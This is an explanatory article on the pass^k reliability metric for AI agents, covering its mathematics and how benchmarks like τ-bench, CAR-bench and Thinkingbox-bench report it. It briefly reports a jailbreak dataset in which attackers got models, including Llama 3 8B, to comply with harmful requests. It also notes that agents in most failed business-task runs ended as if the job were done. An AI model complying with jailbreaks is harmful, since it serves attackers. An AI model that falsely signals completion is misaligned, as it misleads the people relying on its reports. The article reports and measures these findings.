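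A task with a θ of 70% or less has at most a 0.7^8, or 5.8%, chance of succeeding in all eight runs. For the average across the retail tasks to come close to 25%, roughly a fifth or more of them must have had success rates above 70%.

People usually cite the drop in gpt-4o's score from 61% to under 25% as a sign of inconsistency, and they are right, because an agent that always passed or always failed a given task would have stayed at 61%. The drop also shows that gpt-4o was much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

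Yao and colleagues found more direct evidence of such a spread when they ran gpt-4-turbo repeatedly on the retail tasks, because its success rate varied widely from task to task. Tasks differ in difficulty partly because some require more changes. Retail tasks that needed more database writes were harder for gpt-4o.

### Variance within tasks and between tasks

The first two points of the curve are enough to separate an agent's run-to-run variation from the differences between tasks:

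pass^1 − pass^2 = average over tasks of θ × (1 − θ)

pass^2 − (pass^1)^2 = variance of θ between tasks

The top line follows from the definitions, because θ − θ² equals θ × (1 − θ). This is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. It is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves, and it is largest, at 0.25, when θ is 50%. Doubling it gives the chance that one of two runs of the same task succeeds and the other fails, since either run can be the one that fails.

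The bottom line is the textbook formula for a variance, the average square minus the square of the average. Pass^2 is the chance that two runs of the same randomly chosen task both succeed, while (pass^1)^2 is the chance that two runs of separately chosen tasks both succeed. The difference reflects how much more likely a second run of a task is to succeed when the first one did. Milletarì and Kundu derive the same quantity as the covariance between two runs of a task.

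The two variances add up to pass^1 × (1 − pass^1), the total variance of a single run on a randomly chosen task. This total is 0.24 for all three invented agents, and only the split between the two variances differs.

Two real agents make a good comparison because their average success rates are identical. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested each model eight times on each of 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In 25 of the tasks, a simulated bank employee supplies information, approves or refuses payments and sometimes changes the instructions partway through. On these conversational tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and xAI's Grok 4.7 both succeeded in 73 of 200 runs, or 36.5%.

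| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | Average variance within tasks | Variance between tasks | Chance that two runs of a task differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60% | 36% | 0.240 | 0 | 48% |
| Mixed | 60% | 45% | 0.150 | 0.090 | 30% |
| All-or-nothing | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 20.3% | 0.162 | 0.070 | 32% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 16.0% | 0.205 | 0.027 | 41% |

Grok and Gemini had the same number of successes, but Grok's were spread over more tasks, so nearly nine-tenths of its variance was within tasks, against seven-tenths of Gemini's. Grok failed all eight runs on only three tasks but didn't succeed in all eight on any. Gemini failed all eight on six tasks and succeeded in all eight on one. The two models already differed on pass^2, and by k = 4 Gemini's score was more than three times Grok's (10.2% against 3.1%). With 25 tasks, some of this gap may be chance,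 but on a benchmark of any size, pass^k falls faster when the same number of successes is spread more evenly across tasks.

### Why the curve flattens

The drop from one point of the curve to the next is

pass^k − pass^(k+1) = average over tasks of θ^k × (1 − θ)

The drop from pass^k to pass^(k+1) is the chance that the first k runs of a task succeed and the next one fails. This drop can't increase with k, because θ^k, the chance that the first k runs all succeed, can't increase. A decay curve may therefore fall steeply at first and level off later, but it can't get steeper as k grows. The same is true of curves calculated with the counting formula from a single set of runs, so a published curve that gets steeper probably comes from a mistake or from using different data at different values of k.

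The ratio of neighbouring points helps to explain the flattening. Pass^(k+1) divided by pass^k is the chance that one more run succeeds, given that the previous k runs of the task all did. For the mixed agent, this chance is 60% at the start, 75% after one success, 84% after two and 90% after eight. It rises even though the agent hasn't improved, because a streak of successes is much more likely on a task with a θ of 90% than on one with a θ of 30%. Almost all streaks of eight come from the easier half of the benchmark.

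As k grows, θ^k approaches zero for every θ below 1 and stays at 1 when θ is 1. The curve therefore levels off at the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. That share is 60% for the all-or-nothing agent and zero for the mixed agent, although the mixed agent's curve approaches zero slowly.

No evaluation can measure this limit. Suppose the all-or-nothing agent had a θ of 99.9% on its good tasks. Its score would fall from 59.9% at k = 1 to 59.5% at k = 8, which would look flat on an ordinary plot. At k = 1,000 it would be down to 22%, and eventually it would reach zero. A flat stretch is still good evidence that an agent has many tasks with a very high θ. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, for instance, Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.5% on single runs to 47.5% at k = 20. If every task had been equally hard for it, its score at k = 20 would have been 0.03%.

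Pass@k has a matching upper limit. As k grows, it rises towards the share of tasks with θ above zero, since an agent with any chance of success will eventually succeed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes this limit in its model of repeated attempts by combining a block of tasks with θ of exactly zero with a smooth distribution for the rest. The paper notes that a model may fail the tasks in that block only because its budget doesn't allow enough reasoning steps. Likewise, a block of tasks at θ = 1 would give pass^k a floor, which might also disappear if the test conditions changed.

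### When success rates are spread evenly

Suppose that a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In that case,

pass^k = 1 / (k + 1)

If a task's success rate θ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that all k runs succeed is 1/(k + 1). This is the area under θ^k between 0 and 1, but there is also a proof by symmetry. We can simulate each run by drawing another random number from the same range and counting the run as a success if the number is below θ. All k runs succeed exactly when θ is the largest of the k + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so this happens with probability 1/(k + 1).

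This benchmark averages 50%, and its pass^8 is 1/9, or 11.1%. A single task with a θ of 50% has a pass^8 of 0.4%. Each extra run halves the single task's score, an exponential fall that brings it to about one in a million by k = 20. The benchmark, with its even spread of θ, still has a pass^20 of 4.8%, and its score doesn't fall to 1% until k = 99.

On the evenly spread benchmark, the score for each task with a θ below 100% decays exponentially as k grows, but the average falls slowly. The hard tasks contribute almost nothing after a few runs, followed by the moderately hard ones, and the remaining score comes from a shrinking group of tasks with θ close to 100%. At k = 100, most of the score comes from tasks with a θ above about 98%.

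The beta distribution extends this example to other spreads. It has two parameters, α and β, which shape the distribution near 0 and near 1 respectively. With both equal to 1, it is the even spread. When β is below 1, tasks pile up near θ = 1, and when it is above 1, they thin out there. Tironi and colleagues give the resulting pass^k as a product of k fractions:

pass^k = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

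Each fraction is the chance that the next run succeeds, given that every earlier run did. For the even spread, the fractions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the product of the first k cancels to 1/(k + 1).

For large k, the product roughly follows a power law, proportional to k^(−β), so doubling k divides the score by about 2^β regardless of the starting k. The score halves if β = 1, falls to a quarter if β = 2, and keeps 71% of its value if β = 0.5. α affects the height of the curve but not this rate, because tasks with a low θ contribute almost nothing when k is large.

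For example, a beta distribution with α = 0.87 and β = 0.55 has an average of 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%, like gpt-4o's results on τ-bench's retail tasks. It is U-shaped, with more tasks having success rates near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Many other distributions would match the same two numbers, so this one only illustrates the kind of spread that could produce the result.

There is some evidence, though not from agents, that real success rates resemble a beta distribution. Tironi and colleagues' method can combine several beta distributions, with a penalty for extra parameters, but it chose a single one in 95% of its fits to repeated runs. When they predicted pass^k for values of k beyond the number of runs used, the average error was 0.8 points on a set of 3,600 science questions and between 3.5 and 5 points on much smaller sets of mathematics competition problems. But a beta distribution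 puts no share of tasks at exactly θ = 1, so the fitted curve always falls toward zero as k grows, even if there are some tasks the agent would never fail.

### Power laws in repeated attempts

Researchers had already seen this slow decay while studying pass@k. Brown and others (2024) found that as language models made more attempts at a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems left unsolved shrank as a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is odd, because the chance that all k attempts at any one problem fail is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially. They tested the small Pythia models on 128 problems and found that the chance of failure did fall exponentially on each one.

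The spread of success rates again explains this. Problems with a very low θ tend to stay unsolved over many attempts, and if there are enough of them, the average failure rate falls much more slowly than the failure rate on any single problem. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law exactly when the density of tasks near θ = 0 does. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea to forecast pass@k by averaging it over a fitted beta distribution.

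Swapping success and failure makes this theorem apply to pass^k. For large k, pass^k decays as a power law when the density of tasks near θ = 1 follows a power law, as in Tironi and colleagues' formula.

One of the data sets that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed can be read as a pass^k experiment. It came from repeated attempts to jailbreak AI models, which means getting them to comply with requests that their developers trained them to refuse, and it covered 159 harmful requests. If a run counts as a success when the model withstands the attack, pass^k is the share of requests on which the model withstands all k attacks. For most of the models, this share fell approximately as a power law once the attacks had succeeded on most of the requests. It fell faster for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The attackers got that model to comply with every request within their budget, so there was no group of requests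 that it almost always refused to slow the decline.

### Pass@k carries the same information

Although pass@k and pass^k move in opposite directions, anyone who has one of the curves from 1 to k can calculate the other. For two runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both succeed, which the sum has counted twice:

pass@2 = 2 × pass^1 − pass^2

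For three runs, the same kind of bookkeeping gives

pass@3 = 3 × pass^1 − 3 × pass^2 + pass^3

In general, the coefficients are the numbers of ways to choose 1, 2, 3 and more runs out of k, with alternating signs. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* gives the formula in terms of moments. The formula remains valid if pass@k and pass^k are swapped throughout, so it can calculate either score from the other. In the earlier example, an agent had 4, 3 and 1 successes in four runs of three tasks, giving a pass^1 of 66.7% and a pass^2 of 50%. Its pass@2 is therefore 133.3% − 50%, or 83.3%, which matches the direct count.

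The whole curve is necessary. The even agent has a pass@8 of 99.9% and a pass^8 of 1.7%, while the all-or-nothing agent scores 60% on both. Neither of the even agent's scores can be calculated from the other without knowing that all the tasks are equally hard.

Rounding also makes the conversion less accurate. At k = 8 the largest coefficient is 70, and if every published pass^k value is rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, the errors could add up to almost 13 points in pass@8. Calculating pass@k directly from the success counts avoids this problem.

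With n runs per task, the values of pass^k from k = 1 to n determine the share of tasks with no successes, one success, two successes and so on, though not which tasks they were. For example, the share with exactly one failure is n × (pass^(n−1) − pass^n). In the three-task example, this is 4 × (41.7% − 33.3%), or one task in three, which is correct.

### What the curve leaves out

Neither the histogram nor the curve identifies the tasks, so two agents with identical decay curves could succeed on completely different ones. The same problem arises when developers compare two versions of one agent. Further training raised the averages of Milletarì and Kundu's Qwen model, but between 16 and 30 tasks in each domain had a lower observed success rate afterwards. Some of those declines will have been noise, and the average curves can't separate them from the real declines, because a loss on one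 task and a gain on another can cancel out.

The curve also doesn't show why a run failed. On one Bank-World task, Gemini 4 Argon had to divide $40,000 among business partners. In all eight runs it paid out the right total in the wrong shares, apparently because it left a $275 debt out of the calculation. On another task, involving supplier payments, all four models failed every run. In the run that Rupawalla traced, the agent looked up how much of a loan the customer had already used, then left that amount out of the calculation. Both tasks add zero to Gemini's pass^k at every k, although a developer would have to fix a different mistake in each.

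Strict pass-or-fail grading also hides how severe a failure is. In a Bank-World task about financing equipment, both Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 failed all eight runs because they overwrote a note from an earlier review and lost a fact that the bank needed. In five of its runs, Opus also overpaid the suppliers by a total of $21,320, but those runs received the same failing grade as the runs without an overpayment.

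Finally, a pass^k curve can be measured only up to the number of runs per task, and the measured part usually doesn't determine how the rest continues. Suppose one agent's success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, while another agent has a success rate of 78.9% on half of its tasks and 21.1% on the other half. For both, pass^1 is 50%, pass^2 is 33.3% and pass^3 is 25%. A benchmark with three runs per task could not distinguish them, no matter how many tasks it had. At k = 20, however, the first agent scores 4.8% and the second scores 0.4%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* constructs a more extreme pair, whose curves agree exactly up to k = 64, after which one follows a power law and the other falls exponentially.

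Pass^1 and pass^2 determine the rest of the curve only at two extremes. If pass^2 equals pass^1, every θ must be 0 or 1, and the curve stays flat. If pass^2 equals (pass^1)^2, all tasks have the same θ, and pass^k equals (pass^1)^k. Between these extremes, the range of possible later scores can be wide. An agent with the mixed agent's first two scores, 60% and 45%, could have a pass^8 as low as 8% (if it had a θ of 75% on four-fifths of the tasks and zero on the rest) or as high as 36% (if it never failed on 36% of the tasks and had a θ of 37.5% on the others).

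More runs per task narrow this range, sometimes by a lot. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* measured the effect for pass@k, using 10,000 recorded attempts by Llama 3 70B at each of 128 mathematics problems. The expected share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts each was 3.1%. Knowing the exact pass@k curve up to k = 16 would have placed that share between 0.003% and 7.6%, while knowing it up to k = 64 would have placed it between 3.1% and 3.2%.

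## How later agent benchmarks use the metric

Computing pass^8 requires running every task at least eight times, and few of the benchmarks that followed τ-bench have done so. Most run each task three or four times. A couple rank agents by pass^k, others report it as secondary to the average score, and some cite the metric but rely on single runs.

### A customer with a phone

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can talk to the agent but can't change anything. That is a poor model of technical support, where the customer has to restart the device or turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), Sierra's first successor to the benchmark, therefore adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. Thirty of these tools read or change the settings of a mock phone. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, so it can enable roaming on the customer's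 line, but it has to talk the customer through any steps on the phone itself.

A program builds the telecom tasks by combining small faults that have known fixes. It can produce 2,285 combinations, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The grader checks whether the problem is gone at the end, for example whether the phone has service again.

Barres and colleagues ran four models on every task four times at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of single runs in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 49% of telecom runs, about the same as in airline, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k rose to 4. Its telecom successes must have been spread more evenly over the tasks, with fewer tasks that it solved every time. The paper plots these curves without printing the values, so readers can only estimate the difference. It also once describes pass^k as "the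 fraction of k independent runs that succeed", which is the average success rate.

Each extra run gives the simulated customer another chance to make an error that causes the run to fail. Annotators who read samples of the conversations found customer errors that made success impossible in 13% of airline runs, 12% of retail runs and 6% of telecom runs. If these errors occurred at random, a flawless agent would have a pass^4 of only about 57% in airline, 60% in retail and 78% in telecom. The real ceilings are probably higher, because such errors tend to cluster on badly worded tasks, but customer errors are still a reason not to attribute the whole decline in pass^k to the agent.

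### Banking documents and phone calls

In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, which added a banking domain and a voice mode and corrected many of the older tasks. Sierra credits many of the corrections to outside work, including an audit by Amazon and code contributions from Anthropic. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training agents, counts more than 75 fixes in the airline and retail domains. Scores from before and after the corrections are therefore not directly comparable at any k.

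*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain, in which the agent works for a fictional bank whose products and procedures fill 698 documents. A typical task draws on about 19 of them. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page won't know they exist. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent must raise the limit before filing the dispute.

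The researchers ran each of the 97 tasks four times and compared several ways of searching the documents. These included embedding search, where a tool returns the documents closest in meaning to the agent's query, and a command line, which the agent uses to explore the files itself. In another setup, they gave the agent the necessary documents at the start.

| Model and access to documents | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
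|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, command line | 25.5% | 16.8% | 11.9% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, embedding search (Qwen) | 24.7% | 17.0% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, command line | 24.7% | 15.0% | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, documents supplied | 39.7% | 31.6% | 28.4% | 26.8% |

The paper's introduction gives 25.5% as the best single-run result and "at most 13.40%" as the reliability at k = 4. Both figures are correct, but they come from different search methods. GPT-5.2 with a command line scores 25.5% on a single run and drops to 9.3% at k = 4.

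Which search method scores higher therefore depends on k. The command line led by three successful runs out of 388, but embedding search succeeded in all four runs on 13 tasks, compared with nine for the command line. A difference of four tasks is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues tested differences in pass^1 for statistical significance, but not differences in pass^4.

Supplying the documents made Claude Opus 4.5 more consistent as well as more successful. The chance that two runs of a task disagree, which is twice the gap between pass^1 and pass^2, fell from 19.6% with the command line to 16.1% with the documents supplied. It would have been expected to rise, because an average success rate of 40% leaves more room for disagreement than one of 25%. Searching seems to account for part of the variation between runs, perhaps because an agent finds the right page on one attempt and misses it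 on another. The simulated customer was a smaller problem than in the older domains, with critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

The voice part of τ³-bench doesn't use pass^k. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) turned 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls, with simulated callers who interrupt, cough, have accents and call from noisy streets. Voice agents from three companies succeeded in 26% to 38% of these calls, while GPT-5 working in text succeeded in 85% of the same tasks. Ray and colleagues ran each retail condition twice. Pooling the two runs lowered the companies' range on clean audio from 45–71% to 42–68%, so even the averages depended partly on chance. Two runs are enough to calculate pass^2, but the paper reports only pass@1. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later benchmark that tests voice agents in six simulated worlds, does apply pass^k to speech,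 but it introduces the difficulty of its tasks with the single-run result that no system exceeded 67.4% in any world.

### The current banking scores

Sierra's *τ-knowledge* leaderboard update reports both pass^1 and pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leads with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%, or 20 of 97 tasks. Sierra says pass^4 has more than doubled since launch, from 9.3%. Compared with the best pass^4 in the launch paper (13.4%), the increase is closer to 50%. Part of the increase may come from the new set-up, which lets the agent choose between keyword search, embedding search and a command line as it works.

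Scores are higher on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a live leaderboard run by a firm that independently tests AI models. Qwen3.8 Max is first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. First and third place differ by less than one task in 97. The leaderboard gives one score per model and doesn't report pass^k. Qwen's pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51% with an average of 51.3%, so the leaderboard can't show whether banking agents have become dependable or just succeed more often.

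### Reproducing research and booking tickets

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which came out three months after τ-bench, was one of the first benchmarks outside customer service to report an all-runs score. It gives agents the code and data behind published papers. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, work out which command to run and answer questions about the output. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, reached 21% at that level. In the repeated runs, success fell from 22.2% at k = 1 to 8.9% at k = 3, or four of the 45 papers in the test set.

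A small part of such a decline can come from the grader. Seventeen of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary because the papers' code uses random numbers. For these, the grader accepts any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, which should contain 95 of every 100 correct reproductions. An agent that does everything right will still miss the interval about once in 20 runs, and pass^k counts those misses as unreliability. Over three runs, the agent has about a 14% chance of missing at least once.

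Other benchmarks have made the all-runs score their main result. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) asks agents to book tickets for games in six languages and ranks models by pass^3. GPT-5 came first with 91%, and its scores ranged from 93% in Spanish to 87% in Portuguese. The benchmark stops at three runs to limit spending, as GPT-5 alone cost about $70. The paper explains the score slightly inaccurately, suggesting that a request solved in several attempts counts for more than one solved once. With three runs and k = 3, a request solved twice still scores zero.

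CAR-bench awards prizes based on pass^3. The organisers' call for entries (2026) offered $5,000 in API credits for the open track, which ranked entries by pass^3 on hidden tasks. The agents act as a car's voice assistant, though they communicate in text. *Policy as Code* (2026), a competition entry, describes the benchmark as having 58 interconnected tools, 19 policies and 254 public tasks. In some tasks, a needed tool or piece of information is missing, and the agent should admit that it can't help. In others, the request is ambiguous, and the agent has to find out what the driver means.

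Among the baselines on CAR-bench's development leaderboard, GPT-5.2 had the best single-run average (68%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Opus led on pass^3 (58% against 53%). Opus's lead came mostly from ordinary tasks, where its pass^3 was 80%. On tasks with missing tools, it scored 48%, against GPT-5.2's 57%. The overall score weights the three kinds of task equally, so it isn't quite the share of all tasks solved in all three runs. The site labels the single-run scores pass@1, probably correctly, but describes them as success in at least one trial, which would be pass@3.

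The competition has led people to build agents for repeat success. *Policy as Code* restructures the software around the model so that the model doesn't have to make a new decision for each dependent tool call. *TRACE* (2026) gives the agent a growing bank of skills. It reports both pass^k and pass@k for k from 1 to 3 and uses the gap between them to measure inconsistency.

Two general tests of tool use from 2025 also report pass^k alongside the average success rate. On *MCPMark*, which runs 127 tasks four times each, GPT-5 averaged 52.6% and succeeded in all four runs on 33.9% of tasks. On *Toolathlon*, which runs 108 tasks three times each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 38.6% and succeeded in all three runs on 20.4% of tasks.

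*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adopts pass^k but reports k = 1 by default, which is the same as the single-run success rate. It tests agents on 141 requests about industrial equipment, mainly the cooling systems of data centres. In one request, an operator wants a forecast of a chiller's energy use, and the agent should reply that the chiller was off that week, so there is nothing to forecast from. A language model scores the answers for completeness, correct data and verification. If k were raised, any inconsistency in its judgements would count against the agent.

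### Ten runs of a coding agent

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both pass@k and pass^k for their coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests. The agent has to resolve each one in the project's code, and automated tests check the result. The researchers ran every task ten times for each combination of model, surrounding software and temperature.

| Agent | pass@5 | pass^1 | pass^5 | Share of pass^1 kept at k = 5 |
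|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% | 45% |
| Devstral-2 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% | 77% |

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that stronger models find more consistent solutions. These two agents aren't enough to establish that, partly because they ran inside different programs as well as using different models. DeepSWE-preview ran inside R2E-Gym, and Devstral-2 inside nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal program. Running Devstral-2 inside R2E-Gym instead nearly halved its average score, to 34.9%, about the same as DeepSWE-preview's.

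Unusually, the study uses twice as many runs as the k it reports, so its estimates are less coarse than a pass^3 estimate from three runs.

### Longer tasks are a different axis

Success also falls as tasks get longer, a decline easily confused with the one pass^k measures. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse as the number of required actions rose, scoring close to zero beyond seven. Those scores came from single runs of different tasks, whereas pass^k measures repeated runs of the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) separates the two effects by making task length a second axis alongside k.

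If every step of a task succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, doubling the number of steps would lower the success rate as much as requiring two successful runs. A ten-step task would succeed 60% of the time and a twenty-step task 36% of the time, which is also the chance of completing the ten-step task twice in a row.

If an agent always misreads one rule, every task that involves the rule will fail on every run. Longer tasks are more likely to involve the rule, so success falls with length, but repeating a task doesn't change the result. An agent that always solves short tasks and never solves long ones would show a steep decline with length but a flat decay curve over repeated runs. The effect of length is also hard to isolate. In the telecom domain, picture-message problems take six actions on average, compared with about two for loss of service, but they are also a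 harder kind of problem because the agent often has to restore service before it can start on them.

A low score at one value of k may not show whether an agent lacks an ability or has it but uses it unreliably. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) found a pass^3 of zero for 11 of 13 agents on one class of tasks. An agent that never solves such tasks gets that score, and so does one that solves each of them on two attempts out of three, but their pass^1 scores differ.

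### What the AI developers report

OpenAI used an all-runs criterion in December 2024, when it launched o1 pro mode, a version of its o1 model that spends more computation on each question. It counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts, which is pass^4 computed from exactly four runs. Under this criterion, o1's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 78% to 67%, and o1 pro mode's fell from 86% to 80%. The questions were standalone, with no tools or customers. OpenAI said it chose the stricter test to highlight o1 pro mode's main strength, and the model's lead over o1 grew from 8 points to 13.

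Anthropic's "think" tool results, published in March 2025, better show what the metric can add. The tool lets a model stop in the middle of a task and write down its reasoning, without retrieving or changing any data. Anthropic tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, running each of the 50 airline tasks five times.

| Configuration (airline) | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2% | 10.0% |
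| "Think" tool | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking (reasoning before it acts) | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| "Think" tool and a prompt with examples of how to use it | 58.4% | 34.0% |

On its own, the tool raised the average airline score by seven points but left pass^5 unchanged, which a report of averages alone would have hidden. The number of tasks Claude solved on every run stayed at five out of 50, so the extra successes all came on tasks that it still failed sometimes. With the prompt added, the number rose to 17. Anthropic didn't report results for the prompt without the tool, so it is unclear how much the prompt contributed by itself. In retail, where the rules are simpler, the tool raised pass^5 from 58.3% to 62.6% without a special prompt.

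In its January 2026 guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic recommended pass@k when one success is enough and pass^k when users expect the agent to succeed every time. Its example is an agent with a 75% success rate, which has about a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row. As with the flight-rebooking example, the 42% figure holds only if the agent has the same 75% success rate on every task.

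Companies do not routinely follow that advice when they launch models. According to LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, which collects published scores, the model card for Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, recorded in October 2026, gives 94.7% for telecom, 76.7% for airline, 69.9% for retail and 38.1% for banking. Each is a single success rate, with no result for a larger k. One release cannot represent all those of late 2026, but most third-party leaderboards also collect single success rates.

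### How deep the adoption goes

The table below shows what people measured in each case. Its rows can't be used to rank agents because they differ in tasks, models and k.

| Source | Agent or model | What it repeated | Largest k | pass^1 | pass^k at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Telecom support | 4 | 49% | Plotted only |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, command line | Banking support | 4 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
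| Sierra | GPT-5.5 | Banking support | 4 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Ray and colleagues | Best voice agent | Noisy phone calls | 1 | 38% | – |
| Siegel and colleagues | Best agent | Reproducing research | 3 | 22.2% | 8.9% |
| *Ticket-Bench* | GPT-5 | Booking tickets | 3 | – | 91% |
| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | Assisting a driver | 3 | 67% | 58% |
| *MCPMark* | GPT-5 | General tool use | 4 | 52.6% | 33.9% |
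| *Toolathlon* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General tool use | 3 | 38.6% | 20.4% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | Fixing software | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| OpenAI | o1 pro mode | Competition mathematics | 4 | 86% | 80% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tool and prompt | Airline support | 5 | 58.4% | 34.0% |

Only two of these sources go beyond k = 4, and both stop at 5. Studies of reliability itself have used larger values. Rupawalla's simulated banks and the *AgentWorld* experiments used k = 8, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* went up to k = 20. Benchmarks that people use to compare new models mostly stay at k = 3 or 4.

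Cost is the most likely reason for using small values of k. In the banking domain, Claude Opus 4.5 with a command line cost $4.36 in tokens per task, so eight runs of all 97 tasks would cost about $3,400 for one model with one search method. But small values of k are more lenient. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task has a pass^3 of 73% but a pass^8 of only 43%.

The headline number has usually been an average from the start. Yao and colleagues named pass^1 as their main metric for comparing agents. Shi and colleagues put pass^1 in their main results table and the rest of the curve in an appendix. *MAD-OPD* and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which both train agents and test them on τ²-bench, measure success by pass@1. Princeton's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard lists accuracy, along with the lowest and highest results for agents with several runs. Of the benchmarks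 in the table, only *Ticket-Bench* and CAR-bench rank agents by whether every run succeeds.

The omission matters less when averages are high, but it still matters. Kolibri-1's 94.7% average in telecom means its pass^4 is at least 80%, but its pass^8 could be anywhere from 65% to 94.7%. At 65%, about one task in three would fail at least once in eight attempts.

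## Models with similar averages and different repeat success

Microsoft's Thinkingbox-bench, the benchmark behind *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026), runs each task 20 times instead of the usual three or four. The paper's November revision reports results for 18 models on 507 business tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. Two models have average success rates within a point of each other, yet one succeeds in all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks as the other.

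### Business tasks graded on the records

The tasks are set at five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. At the bank and the consulting firm, the agent helps employees with things such as software access, laptops and expenses. The researchers modelled the tasks on confidential support cases from real businesses but invented all the people and records. They don't claim that the mix of tasks is typical of business work.

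In one bank task, a newly promoted employee named Daniel Wright has read-only access to an internal tool and wants permission to edit its data. The bank's policy treats a change of access level as a new access request. In one failed run, the agent tried to grant the access directly, got an error because Daniel already had access to the tool, and never recovered.

A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the person asking for help. Unlike the simulated customer in τ-bench, it opens with the same message in every run, so only its later replies can vary. It stays cooperative, shares only the facts the task gives it, and replies at most ten times.

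The grader compares the final database with the one the task requires and rejects any missing, wrong or extra change. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message, for example to confirm that it didn't reveal confidential information about a hotel. In the other 477 tasks, an agent still passes if it makes the right change but describes it wrongly.

Grading on the records matters because most failed runs look successful. The researchers reviewed about 80,000 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 85% of those runs, the agent ended the conversation as if the job were done. In 67%, it also used a tool that changes records, and the last tool response it received showed no error.

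### GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra swap places

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 succeeds in 65.4% of single runs and GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%. The published scores for 20 successes in a row (pass^20) are 30.6% for GPT-5.4 and 46.9% for Astra. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for the averages barely overlap and those for pass^20 do not overlap (27–35% for GPT-5.4, 43–51% for Astra).

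The number of tasks that each model solved in all, some or none of its 20 runs explains the reversal:

| Model | pass^1 | All 20 runs | Some runs | No runs | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Share of tasks solved in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
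| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |

Astra has 205 fewer tasks with mixed results than GPT-5.4, 103 more that it always solved, and 102 more that it never solved. Its results are more consistent from run to run, but only the additional tasks it always solved raise its pass^20.

The averages don't show this difference because they combine successes on tasks a model solved every time with successes on tasks it solved only sometimes. Of GPT-5.4's 65.4%, 25.2 points come from tasks it solved every time and 40.1 from tasks with mixed results. For Astra, the split is 45.6 and 12.7 points. A success on a task with mixed results counts fully towards pass^1 but adds almost nothing at k = 20, so GPT-5.4 loses most of its score while Astra keeps about four-fifths.

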